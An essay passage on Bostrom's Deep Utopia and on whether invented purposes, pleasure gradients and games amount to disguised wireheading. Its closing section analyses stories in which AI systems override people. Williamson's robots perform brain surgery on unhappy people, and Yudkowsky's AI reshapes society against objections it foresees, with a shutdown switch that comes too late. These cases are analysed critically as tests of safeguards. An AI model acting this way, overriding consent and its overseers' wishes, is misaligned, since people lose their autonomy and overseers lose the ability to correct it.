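According to Hammerton, Bostrom thinks appreciation might also make a life meaningful. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces something of value, and people whose effort is redundant can't do that. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to be a virtuous person who loves the good things that already exist. Perhaps it is, but someone could love them while remaining passive.

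The third ring, autotelic activity (activity done for its own sake), addresses the complaint that bliss is passive. Nozick's first objection to his experience machine was that people want to do things, and autotelic activity lets them. It also holds up better than most effort under deep redundancy. A machine can wash a singer's dishes for her, but it can't do her singing for her, even if it sings better than she does. Alexander gives the example of a stereotypical British aristocrat who walks his dog, plays snooker and reads Jane Austen by the fire. Nobody accuses him of wireheading, although hardly any of this is useful.

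It is less clear how much of an ordinary life would survive. Ginevra Davis, in Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, reports that Bostrom finds many activities people value for themselves are also partly a means to something else, and lose their appeal when they stop being useful. The singer loves to sing, but she also likes cheering up an audience and helping the weaker altos. If machines did both better, she might still go to choir on Thursdays, or she might find that those had been her main reasons for going. Bostrom relies on the last two rings, invented goals and ties to other people, to replace some of what she would lose.

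### A mood that still responds to events

David Pearce, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom, is at least as favorable to pleasure as Bostrom is, but he objects to wireheading because it stops pleasure from guiding behavior. His *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (2019) argues that direct brain stimulation is incompatible with intelligence because it is uniformly rewarding. Feelings guide people by changing, and a feeling that never varies carries no information. For example, people try to make up after a quarrel because making up feels better than quarreling.

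Pearce would instead raise the hedonic set-point, the level to which a person's mood returns after good or bad events. People would still have better and worse moments, which he calls "gradients of bliss", but even the worst would feel good. On his website, HedWeb (2026), he compares this to lovemaking, which has peaks and dips but is generally pleasant throughout.

The difference is easy to see with made-up numbers, on a scale where 0 is neutral.

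| Event | The singer's mood today | With her set-point raised by 20 | In uniform bliss |
|---|---|---|---|
| An old friend rejoins the choir | +8 | +28 | +30 |
| A good rehearsal | +5 | +25 | +30 |
| A quarrel with the conductor | −4 | +16 | +30 |
| Her hand touches a hot pan | −9 | +11 | +30 |

If the four events are equally likely, her mood today carries 2 bits of information about which one has happened (the base-2 logarithm of 4). Raising every number by 20 doesn't change the differences between them, so her mood would still carry 2 bits. In uniform bliss her mood has only one value and carries 0 bits, so she would leave her hand on the pan unless something else warned her.

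Pearce has some evidence that people can be very happy and still function. In an interview, *The Hedonistic Imperative* (Pearce and Joy, 2025), he points to people such as Jo Cameron, who has an unusually high set-point for happiness, and says he wants researchers to study them for hidden problems. But Cameron is an awkward example because she also can't feel pain, one of the signals that his plan would have to replace.

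He also says that a higher set-point needn't change anyone's values or relationships, which would be a useful protection against altered wants. But he calls this "the homely story I tell a conservative audience" and expects life to change beyond imagination. Asked whether human-like minds have a place in the future, he answers that archaic humans should be "reprogrammed or retired".

Even if gradients work as claimed, they leave a lot of room for wireheading. Pearce says that the dips needn't be deep. If the singer's four moods were 29.7, 29.8, 29.9 and 30, they would still carry 2 bits of information as long as her brain could tell them apart, and her life would feel almost exactly like uniform bliss. A machine could also choose what her mood responds to, for example by setting it at 30 when she lies still and at 11 when she stands up. Her feelings would then respond accurately to events,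 but she would hardly ever get up.

The more basic difficulty is that something other than feelings could carry the information. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom imagines a layer of sensors, too thin to see or feel, that would pull a hand off a hot plate without pain. Pearce accepts that people could have unvarying bliss if they handed all such signalling to AI that feels nothing, though he calls this more radical than his own plan. If a superintelligence can notice problems for people, usefulness is no longer a reason to keep gradients, just as it was no longer a reason to keep boredom. To have a reason to keep them, the singer would need to want her mood to respond to her life for its own sake. She might, for instance, want to be a little less happy on the day a friend moves away.

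Pearce's argument also applies only to minds that have tasks. Hedonium has none, so it needs no information. Pearce suggests filling the rest of the reachable universe with it and leaving an island of minds that live on gradients of well-being, a compromise much like Bostrom's preserve in the Milky Way. He expects few objections, because most people wouldn't care if someone turned a rock on the far side of the moon into bliss.

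### Taking turns

In *Wireheading Done Right*, Gómez Emilsson (2016) asks how people could feel good all the time without losing the ability to look after themselves. He distinguishes three kinds of euphoria: fast euphoria from stimulants, exercise or anticipation; slow euphoria from opioids, a massage or a hug; and spiritual euphoria from meditation, philosophy or psychedelics.

Drugs fail as a permanent source of the first two layers because the brain adapts to them. Each dose has less effect, and coming down brings anxiety or depression. Electrodes seem to avoid this, but they can trap people in one activity. Fast euphoria reinforces whatever someone is doing at the time, which is why people on methamphetamine may repeat one pleasant task for tens of hours.

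His solution is to change how one mood leads to another. He had already studied these transitions in mood reports from hundreds of thousands of social network users, who chose from 176 words, and found that people tended to stay within clusters of emotions. In his design, each kind of euphoria temporarily weakens itself and makes a different kind easier to reach. His imaginary wireheads, Leona and Link, wake up full of zest for work, become creative and spiritual in the afternoon, and fall asleep in deep calm. They are always happy but never feel compelled to stay in one state.

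This deals with craving better than Pearce's gradients do, since the singer would lose interest in any one pleasure before it could take over her life. But if zest arrives every morning however the rehearsal went, she can't use it to judge how the choir is doing. Gómez Emilsson therefore lists other traits that a good wirehead would need, including an accurate picture of her surroundings and protection against mind control. That protection could help against a machine that altered her wants, but only if control could be distinguished from improvement, and he doesn't explain how to do that.

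Gómez Emilsson insists on these traits partly because he fears competition. Blissful people who can't work would lose out to "pure replicators", minds that don't care how anything feels and put all their resources into surviving and multiplying. That is a good reason to stay functional where people have to earn a living, but in Bostrom's world they don't, and being functional makes Leona no more employable than someone lying motionless. Gómez Emilsson hopes that people could earn a living by discovering and selling valuable new states of consciousness, but a superintelligence might be better at that too.

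### What brain editing can supply

The technology that produces pleasure could also produce much of what Bostrom adds to it. Alexander notes that people often describe an MDMA trip as the most meaningful experience of their lives, and that utopians could easily make a brain see "a world in a grain of sand". He thinks the remaining worry is that people would feel happy and fulfilled but be wrong to feel that way.

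Whether texture helps depends largely on what the machine edits. If it improves the singer's hearing, her joy still comes from listening to the mass. But if it makes a doorbell sound as profound as Bach, the doorbell hardly matters, and she might as well be wireheading. Activity has the same weakness, since Peer carves his table legs entirely for the sake of it. Using Peer as an example, Chace notes that Bostrom's utopians could abolish boredom but not "boringness". But anyone who calls such a life boring despite the person's enthusiasm for it needs a standard that doesn't depend on that person's feelings.

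Reviewers complain that Bostrom doesn't choose one answer. Robin Hanson, on his blog Overcoming Bias, quotes another reviewer who called the book "more of a survey of all possible answers". Hanson adds that the answers mostly suit people like Bostrom, who has little to say about honour, conquest or having countless descendants. The Spectator reports that Bostrom apologises for the "hodgepodge".

Bostrom told Greenberg that the book wasn't meant to defend a thesis. He hopes it will prepare whoever has to decide what the future should contain, so that they don't settle the question with an offhand reaction. That is a reasonable aim, but it means the book sets no rule for how many of the five rings a good life needs. The singer could take only the first ring. Bostrom gives her reasons to want the others, but if they don't persuade her, she can still choose wireheading.

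The rings also don't rule out altered-want wireheading, because they describe the life someone ends up with and not how she came to want it. Davis objects that people in a plastic utopia would want to change themselves, and wonders what world Bostrom is writing about. Cuthbertson quotes Bostrom's recommendation to look for the best trajectory instead of the best state, which could help. On that view, the singer's seven years of small edits could be a bad trajectory even if she was delighted with the result. Bostrom would still have to specify which changes make a trajectory bad.

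Bostrom says least about force, because he assumes people have built superintelligence safely and ethically. A machine that counted all of the first three rings, not only pleasure, would have reason to get the singer out of bed. But it could still raise her mood, sharpen her hearing and make her sing without asking her first.

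## Invented purposes, social ties and the charge of disguised wireheading

A machine that made the singer practise her scales every morning would exercise her voice without giving her a purpose, because nothing she wanted would depend on her effort. Bostrom's last two rings add things that do. In the fourth, artificial purpose, she sets herself a goal she can reach only by her own effort. In the fifth, sociocultural entanglement, other people care whether she does something herself and how she does it.

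### Why golfers don't carry the ball

Bostrom used golf to explain artificial purpose to Greenberg. A golfer wants to get a ball into 18 holes in order. Doing so is of no use to anyone, and she could do it faster by carrying the ball. Golf gives her something to do only because the goal includes a limit on the means, so carrying the ball to the hole doesn't count.

People in a solved world could protect other activities from machines in the same way. If the singer's goal is to climb Everest on foot, a machine that uses advanced technology to put her on the summit in a second has made her fail. Alexander points out in his *Book review* that people can already get to the top by helicopter, and that everyone regards that as cheating.

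The philosopher Bernard Suits worked out the structure of such goals in *The Grasshopper* (1978), a dialogue whose hero is the idle grasshopper from Aesop's fable. The Marginalian (2026) quotes his short definition of playing a game, "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles", but his full definition has four parts.

| Part of the definition | In golf |
|---|---|
| A result that someone could describe without mentioning the game (the "prelusory goal", from the Latin for "game") | The ball is in the hole |
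| Permitted means | Hitting it with a club |
| Rules that forbid efficient means in favour of less efficient ones | No carrying or throwing |
| Players who accept the rules just because they make the activity possible (the "lusory attitude") | Golfers who want to play golf |

Winning is a separate goal, since nobody can describe it without mentioning the game. Suits also sets apart whatever a player hopes to get from taking part, such as exercise, company or a feeling of purpose, which he doesn't count, strictly speaking, as part of the game.

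Suits's definition requires consent, because the attempt has to be voluntary. If a machine blocked the singer's path with walls she had never agreed to climb, she would not be playing a game. A machine therefore can't impose an artificial purpose in Suits's sense, though it could change her until she agreed to one.

### The Grasshopper's utopia

Suits's Grasshopper imagines a world where machines supply everything people need and nobody has any troubles. He concludes that its inhabitants would have nothing to do except play games. A man who builds a house by hand when he could get one just by asking is playing a game of house-building. Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), a blog by the philosopher John Danaher, stresses that the stakes of these games are low because players earn no money and gain no opportunities by winning.

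The Grasshopper then has a vision of how this could go wrong, in which the inhabitants realise they have only been playing games and can't bear it. Some convince themselves that hand-built houses are better, while others cease to exist. Research Outreach describes this as a choice between mass delusion and oblivion, which Suits never resolved.

Danaher is more optimistic about games. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he considers whether people could stay useful by merging with machines, and concludes that this is riskier and less attractive than it looks. He prefers a "Virtual Utopia", in which people retreat into worlds that technology creates for them. He concedes that this looks like giving up, but the Dublin Review of Books quotes his claim that "the arc of human history bends towards the utopia of games". According to Vector's review of the book, he expects people there to keep their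 agency, choose among many utopias, and stay connected to the real world. If he is right about that connection, a virtual utopia is much less worrying than Nozick's tank, because a player who knows that she is playing, and whose opponents are real, still does things and still has other people in her life.

On his blog, Danaher also examines an objection from Christopher Yorke, who asked what kinds of games Suits's utopians would play and argued that their utopia is unintelligible. The question is fair because chess and golf seem too little to occupy people who may live for a million years. But nobody in 1400 could have described a video game, so our failure to imagine better games is weak evidence that nobody will invent any.

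### When it matters who does it

Bostrom grants that invented purposes, such as getting a golf ball into a hole, are "fake purposes in some sense", since nobody needs the ball to be there. He thinks other people's wishes can give us more natural purposes. If a man wants his friend to have what she wants, and she wants him to do something himself, he can't delegate it. Greenberg gives the example of a couple who ask a friend to speak at their wedding and may be disappointed if an AI wrote every word, however good the speech is.

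Many ordinary purposes have this form. Cuthbertson mentions caring for someone you love, making a gift by hand, and a child drawing a picture for its parents. A superintelligence could draw a much better horse than a six-year-old can, but the parents want their child to have drawn it. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), Bostrom says some paid work might survive for a similar reason, because people may insist on a human priest, politician or prostitute even if a machine could do everything the human does.

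In the same interview, he imagined a robot that secretly takes a parent's place and does the job better. Even if nobody ever noticed, he thought something would be lost, because the relationship was between two particular people. The same objection applies to the android that replaced Phoebe in Carlsmith's example.

The other person doesn't have to be alive. Alexander suggests that a hard-working grandmother may have wanted her descendants to remember her, which only they can do. Similarly, if a tradition requires its own people to take part, robots wouldn't be continuing it even if they performed its rituals flawlessly.

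Bostrom compares reasons like these to stars, which are still there during the day but hidden by the sun's brightness. Today, pain and injustice take up most of our attention. If those problems were gone, he thinks, people could properly give more weight to "quiet" values such as honouring ancestors or giving their lives a beautiful shape.

However, a social purpose needs other people who still want something. If the singer's friends all choose wireheading, nobody will care whether she comes to rehearsal. Bostrom also suggests that AI companions might be better company than humans. Greenberg said he would care a great deal whether they were conscious, and Bostrom replied that some of them might be. A machine could then create as many people who need the singer as she likes. One reader on Astral Codex Ten suggested something similar for status, giving everyone who wants to rank highly a supply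 of humanlike minds that don't care about rank.

The Bayesian Investor blog's *Book review* points out how much of *Deep Utopia* relies on social interaction, and criticizes Bostrom for passing too quickly over Eastern traditions that discourage attachment to purpose. If people can live well without purposes, they don't need to invent any, which would solve Bostrom's problem. But the singer would then lose one of her reasons for refusing bliss, unless she had also learned not to be attached to pleasure.

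### From purpose to meaning

For Bostrom, a purpose is something worthwhile that takes effort over time and draws on a person's abilities. Matthew Hammerton writes in his review that Bostrom calls his theory of meaning "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose". According to a reader on Goodreads, Bostrom sets three conditions for a purpose to give a person's life meaning: it must encompass her life, she must have strong reason to embrace it, and that reason must come from outside her everyday existence.

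A golf trophy fails the first condition for most golfers and the third for nearly all of them. A nun's devotion to God would meet all three if God exists. The singer's loyalty to an old choral tradition is a borderline case, because the theory doesn't make clear how far outside everyday life a reason must come from.

The second and third conditions help guard against wireheading because they concern reasons rather than feelings. A drugged singer who counted ceiling tiles all day might feel that it was meaningful, but by this standard the feeling would be mistaken, because the singer would have no strong reason to count them.

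Even so, the theory doesn't exclude a life of motionless bliss, because Bostrom allows that appreciating the good may be enough. Someone who lay still for a thousand years in rapturous contemplation of God could qualify. Hammerton complains that Bostrom doesn't systematically defend his theory against its rivals, so a machine's builders would have little reason to choose it over a theory that gave a different answer.

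### What the charge says

Suppose the singer has nothing left to do and asks the machine for something to live for. It suggests climbing Everest, and she spends ten happy years in training. A critic could call this wireheading in disguise. If the goal exists only to produce a feeling of purpose, anything else that produced the same feeling would do just as well, including a wire in her brain that didn't require ten years of training.

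One can test the charge with Yudkowsky's argument about Stock's pills, by asking whether the singer would take a pill that gave her the feeling of purpose without the climb. If she would take it and cancel the expedition, the mountain was only a means to that feeling and the charge is correct, but if she would refuse it because she wants to climb, the charge is mistaken.

Vossen's answer to Suits's paradox fails this test. As Research Outreach describes her proposal, the goal of life is the mindful state of "being-in-the-zone", reached through magnificent games. But if the state is the goal, a superintelligence that could produce it directly would have no reason to use the games. Vossen could reply that people have to be absorbed in something, but a machine could meet that condition by giving them a dream of a game.

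The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen gives a better defence in *Games: Agency as Art* (2020). He distinguishes achievement play, in which someone plays because she wants to win, from striving play, in which she takes on the desire to win for the sake of the struggle. A striving player tries hard to win at chess on Saturday and doesn't care on Sunday that she lost. Nguyen therefore accepts part of the charge, that people adopt some goals for the sake of something else. But they can do so for the struggle itself, which is an activity that a pill would leave out even if it supplied the feeling.

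Nguyen also observes that people often can't get a feeling by aiming at it. A rock climber who wants a quiet mind has to think about the next hold. This is a weaker defence because it depends on the limits of present technology. A wire could quieten her mind while she sat at home.

Suits's definition of game-playing can't distinguish players who are striving from those who are after a feeling. Antunes argues in *Utopia, "Game-Playing," and Formalism* that both the definition and the utopia rest on form, and two golfers can follow the same rules with the same attitude toward them even if only one would take the pill.

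### A game, a danger, a pledge and an implant

The charge of disguised wireheading is weakest when someone simply chooses a game. If the singer takes up chess because she likes working out what her opponent is planning, a memory of having won would be no substitute for playing. The charge would apply to a player who only wants to feel clever, and nothing in the rules of chess prevents him from giving up the game for wireheading.

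Real danger doesn't prove that a purpose is genuine. If the singer could lose her fingers to frostbite, the climb has consequences outside her head, but that doesn't show why she is climbing. A thrill-seeker may want only the terror and the relief, and need the danger to get them, much as some gamblers need to risk money they can't afford to lose. If a machine offered her the same feelings in an armchair, she might accept. The charge of disguised wireheading would be right about her, even though the danger was real.

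In the third case, a friend of the singer pledges to be sad unless she climbs Everest, and uses technology to make sure that he will be. She cares about him, so she has a real reason to climb. Arena Magazine calls this the "gift of purpose". Bostrom admits that such a bare version is "a bit hokey", and Alexander finds it gimmicky. The reader's notes on Goodreads describe a more drastic but no less contrived version, in which the friend arranges to be dropped into a pool of lava unless you prove a theorem in time without help from AI.

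The charge fails against the climber, because a pill that made her feel useful would leave her friend just as sad. It may succeed against the friend if he only wanted her to feel needed, because he then risked a lot of misery to serve a feeling of hers. If she has a 60 per cent chance of reaching the summit, and he will be miserable for a year if she doesn't, the pledge gives him nearly five months of misery on average. A machine that cared only about happiness would cancel the pledge by cheering him up, so the pledge also requires a machine that lets people stay sad when they have chosen to.

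If he wanted her to be needed, he succeeded, but only by inventing the need. People already accept mild versions of this. Sponsors promise a charity £100 if a friend finishes a marathon, though they could give the money anyway. Alexander's more natural version is a contest that a whole community cares about, such as the World Cup. The supporters would care even if the players had plenty of other purposes, so the need is less artificial than the friend's.

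Honouring the dead is less open to the charge of disguised wireheading than any of these. If the singer visits her grandmother's grave every November because her grandmother asked her to, and finds it cold and dull, the visit may give nobody a pleasant feeling. She could stay away and take a pill for the guilt, but she would regard that as breaking her promise.

Suppose the machine gives the singer a passion for climbing without asking her, much as Peer's exoself gave him a passion for table legs. She trains for years, and when someone offers her the feeling of the summit in a pill, she refuses with contempt, so she passes the test. But the machine chose Everest only because wanting it would keep her content, and a passion for ceiling tiles would have worked just as well. The charge of disguised wireheading is therefore right about the machine, even though she wants to reach the summit itself.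 A safeguard based only on her present wants would miss this, so it would also have to take into account whether she would have agreed before the change.

She might have asked for the passion herself because she was bored. That resembles taking up a hobby in the hope of coming to love it, except that she might discover she hates an ordinary hobby. The implanted passion rules that out, so her enthusiasm is no evidence that climbing suits her.

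One Astral Codex Ten reader went further, arguing that purposelessness is only an emotional state, so engineers could design future minds to find everything they do purposeful. Another compared this to Nietzsche's "last man", who invents happiness by suppressing whatever in himself might object. If lying motionless feels as purposeful as raising a child, the feeling no longer has anything to do with purposes. The charge of disguised wireheading is true of this proposal, which replaces pleasure with a feeling of purpose.

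### When everyone knows who will win

Alexander doubts that sport would survive a superintelligence's knowledge of bodies and training. Success at weight-lifting depends on both, and the sport is exciting partly because nobody fully understands either. If a computer could tell every lifter exactly how much he would lift in two years, the few with the best genes would compete to follow the perfect programme most precisely. In Alexander's example, one of them misses a session for his mother's funeral and can no longer win.

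He concedes that team games are harder to predict. The computer might give the Red Sox a 78.6 per cent chance of winning because it can't predict a gust of wind. An even match has 1 bit of uncertainty by the standard measure, and this one has about 0.75, so the forecast leaves about three-quarters of the suspense. A handicap could restore the rest. Players could also choose not to see the forecast, just as people avoid hearing the score of a match they have recorded. Bostrom suggested to Bi that ignorance might become scarce enough to save for special occasions.

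Computers solved draughts in 2007, proving that perfect play by both sides always ends in a draw, but people still enjoy the game because neither player is perfect. Alexander's objection therefore seems right about weight-lifting but much weaker for games that require decisions.

His second worry is that athletes could buy their bodies. If everyone lives in a robot body, the richest competitor gets the best one and wins. If people keep biological bodies, parents can choose each other for their genes. Preventing this might take "some kind of Luddite surveillance state", and competitors would use their talent to argue over the rules.

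Suits has a good answer to part of this, because the rules of games have always forbidden efficient means. Some sailing races require identical boats, and a future race could require identical bodies. Competitors might then buy better concentration, so the organisers would have to decide, somewhat arbitrarily, which advantages to allow. The arbitrariness would ruin a contest meant to find the naturally best athlete, but it would matter less to people who wanted a good race.

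Alexander imagines that far more intelligent people could work out which religion, if any, is true. If none is, they would lose a major source of purpose. If one is, and everybody knows exactly what each act of worship achieves, going to church might be no more meaningful than doing one's taxes. He also asks how people with no unmet needs could pray, or how they could atone if they could edit out their sinfulness.

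The comparison with taxes shows that certainty would remove faith but not purpose, because people still have to pay their taxes. On Bostrom's theory of meaning, a God whose existence nobody doubted could supply an unusually strong reason from outside everyday life. An atheist can also fast on Yom Kippur because her grandparents did, but it is less clear whether her great-grandchildren would continue a fast that nobody in the family had believed in for a century.

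Alexander wonders whether someone who regretted learning the truth could have that knowledge erased and her intelligence reduced so that she couldn't work it out again. The charge of disguised wireheading fits this case rather well, because she would be giving up knowledge of the world to get back a state of mind.

### Dying where nobody may help

Alexander's favourite passages in *Deep Utopia* are a few brief references to places where utopia is suspended. A climber might feel that climbing Everest doesn't count if tiny robots will catch her whenever she slips. In what Alexander calls a utopia-free zone, there are no robots, and a climber who dies stays dead. Alexander says Bostrom suggests this but doesn't follow it up.

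Climbers would have far more to lose than they do now. Suppose an ascent carries a 1 per cent risk of death. A woman with 40 years left to live loses, on average, about five months by attempting it. If she had a million years left, she would lose 10,000 years on average. She would need a much safer mountain to keep the expected loss at five months.

Alexander's hardest question is what the machine should do if a climber falls into a crevasse and, as she lies dying, shouts that she regrets her choice and wants to be saved. If the machine always rescues people who shout, the zone is hardly different from anywhere else, because almost everyone in a crevasse will shout. An agreed safe word has the same problem, though climbers who are knocked unconscious would still be in some danger. If the machine never responds, it lets a person die while she begs for a rescue it could easily carry out.

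Defenders of the strict zone can appeal to the werewolf contracts that keep Wright's citizens from addictions, but those contracts are supposed to benefit the signer's later self. The dying climber gets nothing from her contract except the knowledge that the danger was real. CEV would probably favour saving her too, since it would only have to extrapolate her wishes to the next morning, when she would very likely be grateful.

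Yet always following the latest wish would be disastrous in other cases. The woman who begs for a wire after a first evening of stimulation would get one, and so would the woman whose wants the machine has changed. A more defensible rule would depend on what has changed since the first choice. A machine directly altered these two women's wants, whereas the climber's wants may be the same as ever while her circumstances have become much worse. This rule favours saving the climber, so a zone with real deaths could exist only as an exception to it.

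The machine could preserve some danger without that exception. It could save her life but leave her frostbite untreated, or ban her from the mountain for a century. Or it could stay away and leave other climbers free to attempt a rescue, as they do on Everest now, which would also give them an important purpose. But if they failed, the machine wouldn't be innocent, because it could have saved her and she would know it.

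If zones can remove people's knowledge as well as the possibility of rescue, Alexander sees no obvious place to stop. People might farm in a village where they go hungry if the corn fails, or forget who they are and live as Napoleon for a century. The farmers have real neighbours and depend on a real harvest, but Napoleon's soldiers may have no minds. In that case, his purposes exist mainly to give one person an exciting century, and he is inside an experience machine even if he chose it because he was tired of bliss.

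### Getting by

Some people would still want to make a large and unique contribution to the world, and Bostrom offers them little. Alexander replies that most people don't make one now, but are "just sort of getting by" and could continue to do so in utopia.

*Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024) quotes a related argument from a 2024 essay by Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. He thinks it is very likely a mistake to believe a task is meaningless simply because an AI could do it better. Most people aren't the best in the world at anything, and this doesn't seem to bother them much. The singer, for example, still goes to choir on Thursdays even though she could hear a better one on a recording. People also enjoy many activities that have no economic value.

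Gregory Conti fears that AI will take away the achievements through which people develop their abilities and find a vocation. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) answers that Conti assumes machines will leave nothing worth attempting. It adds that neither leisure nor having to earn a living guarantees a meaningful life.

These replies refute the idea that only necessary effort can matter. If playing chess or climbing mountains is not wireheading now, it doesn't become wireheading when people no longer have to earn a living. But Amodei concedes that people today can also contribute through comparative advantage, which means that it can make sense to leave a task to someone less able when the most able worker is busy with something more valuable. That might not last if the most able worker could be copied for almost nothing. And "getting by" usually includes being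 useful to somebody. The singer's Thursday evenings are already optional, but on Friday morning she has patients, pupils or children who would be worse off without her.

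## Fiction about machines that satisfy people too narrowly

Fiction writers described people with nothing useful left to do long before Bostrom did. Five stories are good tests of the safeguards, because each author gives a powerful machine (or, in one case, an alien species) a kind aim and some rules to obey, and then works out what follows. In these stories, whoever is in charge serves one thing that people want and neglects the rest. This mistake is more general than stimulating the brain with electrodes, which hardly features in them.

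| Story | The aim | The limits | Are people content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "With Folded Hands" (Jack Williamson, 1947) | Serve people and guard them from harm | Robots obey orders unless someone might get hurt | Only after brain surgery |
| *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* (Roger Williams, 2002) | Let no human come to harm | Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics | Many seem to be, but the heroine isn't |
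| "Failed Utopia #4-2" (Yudkowsky, 2009) | Make people happy | 107 precautions, one of which is a shutdown condition | Not yet, but the AI expects them to be within about a week |
| "Three Worlds Collide" (Yudkowsky, 2009) | End suffering | The aliens agree to change themselves too | They would be, once changed |
| "Friendship is Optimal" (Iceman, 2012) | Satisfy people's values "through friendship and ponies" | The AI must have consent | Almost all of them |

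People fight back in the stories by Williamson and Williams. In the other three stories, they end up satisfied, or would if they gave in, and it is much harder to say what has gone wrong.

### Robots that operate on the unhappy

In "With Folded Hands", robots called humanoids arrive in a small town where Underhill sells cruder machines. Their Prime Directive is "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". Customers sign over their property, and the humanoids do everything for them. But people can hurt themselves in many ways, so the humanoids soon stop them from driving cars or handling sharp tools.

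The humanoids also treat unhappiness as harm, so they drug people who stay miserable or operate on their brains. Sledge, who invented the humanoids, regrets it and tries to destroy the central machine that controls them. They stop him and remove what they call a brain tumour, and he wakes up cheerful and convinced that he only imagined inventing them. Underhill is terrified of the same operation, so he assures the humanoids that he is perfectly happy. He sits with folded hands because they have left him nothing to do.

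The instruction to obey should have been the safeguard, but in practice safety overrides it, and almost any order involves some risk. A rule that let people refuse protection would have prevented most of this, and a rule that required consent to surgery would have saved Sledge's mind. CEV would also have worked well, since people would object as soon as someone described the plan to them.

Underhill's lie also points to a problem with letting a machine check its work by asking people whether they are happy. Sledge would say yes because he has had the operation, and Underhill would say yes because he fears it. Everyone in a town could say yes without anyone having answered freely.

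### An AI that grants nearly every wish

The three laws in Asimov's robot stories are ranked by priority. A robot may not injure a human or, by doing nothing, allow one to come to harm. It must obey humans unless that would break the first law, and it must protect itself unless that would break either of the others. In Roger Williams's novel The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect, a programmer named Lawrence builds these laws into a computer called Prime Intellect. It discovers how to control matter directly, and the first law doesn't allow it to let people die. It makes everyone young and immortal, moves them into a universe it controls completely, and gives them nearly anything they ask for.

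The humanoids and Prime Intellect both put safety first, but the humanoids take away the kitchen knives, while Prime Intellect lets people do almost anything because it can repair any injury, including death. The same ranking of rules can therefore lead to severe restriction or almost complete freedom, depending on what the machine is able to fix. Testing Asimov's laws on a weak machine would reveal little about how a strong one would apply them.

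The heroine, Caroline, was a very old woman close to death when Prime Intellect rescued her. She is now famous for having herself killed in spectacular ways, and Prime Intellect revives her each time. She hates living in a world where nothing she does has consequences. She tracks down Lawrence, and together they push Prime Intellect into a conflict between its laws that it can't resolve. They wake on an empty Earth and start a family without any technology.

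Caroline wanted only a way out, and a rule that let people leave for good would have given her one. Without such a rule, she ends everyone's paradise to escape her own. Her misery is a good argument for letting people leave, but not for ending the paradise for everyone else. Williams tells the story mostly from the viewpoint of people who are sick of the paradise, so readers can't know how many others were content.

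The laws also do little to prevent wireheading that a person chooses. If the choir singer asked Prime Intellect for permanent bliss, it would have to obey unless it counted bliss as harm, and the laws don't define harm.

### One hundred and seven precautions

The programmer in Yudkowsky's "Failed Utopia #4-2" wants an AI to make people happy, and he has read enough stories about wishes to be careful. His AI doesn't want to lie, arrange people's lives from outside or tamper with their minds. He keeps adding precautions until there are 107. The AI becomes superintelligent sooner than he expects, and the change takes about three hours.

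Stephen Grass wakes up young again, in a stone cell, next to the most beautiful woman he has ever seen, a conscious person who is five minutes old. The AI explains that men and women can make each other somewhat happy but not as happy as possible, because neither is close enough to what the other wants in a partner. It won't edit their minds to fix this, so it has created ideal partners for both, and has moved all the men to Mars and all the women somewhere far away. Stephen has lost his wife and daughter. The AI has also stopped him ageing, made lethal violence impossible and provided plenty of food.

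The AI knows that its programmer would be appalled, and it can predict every argument Stephen will make, but this knowledge gives it no reason to stop. Yudkowsky had tried to explain the same point to Hibbard about machines that understand people perfectly well. None of the 107 precautions makes the AI stop when one person objects, because the programmer knew that people are often wrong about what will make them happy. That is sensible, and CEV starts from a similar idea, but CEV corrects people's mistakes to find out what they would want, whereas this AI corrects them to make people happy. If a precaution had given weight to what Stephen would still refuse once he knew all the facts, his family would have stayed together.

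One of the precautions is an off switch that makes the AI die if 90 per cent of humanity asks it to. When Stephen asks, the figure is 89.8 per cent, which would have been about 14 million people short with the 2009 population. The AI disappears moments later, but Mars stays as it is. Because people can trigger the shutdown only after the AI has rebuilt the world, it can stop the AI's second plan but can't prevent the first. A Last Judge would have seen the outcome in advance. Some readers thought the AI should have had to put everything back before it died, but by then that would have meant getting rid of billions of newly created people.

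The switch also depends on how quickly the AI acts. Everyone objected on the same day because the AI changed everything at once. If it had introduced the new partners one at a time over thirty years, the share of people objecting might never have come near 90 per cent.

One reader argued that the AI had used the new partners to change people's desires wholesale. Another was most horrified that the men and women would need decades to build spacecraft, and would no longer want to reunite by the time they could. This is altered-want wireheading, or something very close to it, even though the machine never touches a brain. It also exposes a weakness in Yudkowsky's advice to change people's surroundings before their minds, because surroundings can change minds thoroughly. *31 Laws of Fun* has a more specific rule that would have helped. It warns against offering people artificially perfect partners,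 because life is simpler and poorer when people need each other less. It suggests changing men and women slightly instead, until most people can find a partner on their own.

Yudkowsky was surprised by how many readers liked the world in his story. One called it an epic improvement on the present. Others pointed out that he had forgotten gay people, and everyone with a friend or parent of the opposite sex. He wondered how bad he would have to make a utopia before people stopped defending it. Yet he said he would probably press a button that replaced our world with the fictional one, because people are dying now and the survivors would have time to build a better AI. A reader suggested the word "mehtopia" for a future that is much better than the present but much worse than it could have been.

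He added that he didn't intend the story as a likely outcome, or even an attainable one. He thought most programmers this careless would kill everyone. Getting an AI to understand and follow 107 precautions would already be an enormous achievement, and someone who could do that would probably not have overlooked the simplest objection.

### Aliens who can't bear human pain

In "Three Worlds Collide", the crew of a human spaceship meet two alien species. The Babyeaters regard eating most of their own children as the heart of morality, though the children are conscious and suffer terribly. The crew want to stop them. The Super Happy People, who are much more powerful than the humans or the Babyeaters, removed pain from their own lives long ago and are as distressed by human suffering as the humans are by the Babyeaters.

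The Super Happy People propose a compromise. The Babyeaters will eat only offspring that have not yet become conscious, humans will give up pain, and the Super Happy People will adopt some of the values of the other two species. The offer is fair in the sense that everyone has to change, but the Super Happy People don't intend to let anyone decline.

A consent rule would let the humans keep their pain, but it would also protect the Babyeaters, and the crew don't think the Babyeaters' consent is what matters. A narrower rule that lets people keep their own suffering but not inflict it on others seems better. An adult who wants to go on feeling grief harms nobody. But her children have never agreed to toothache, so under this rule the aliens would have a case for stepping in. The humans can't easily reject that case while planning to rescue the Babyeaters' young.

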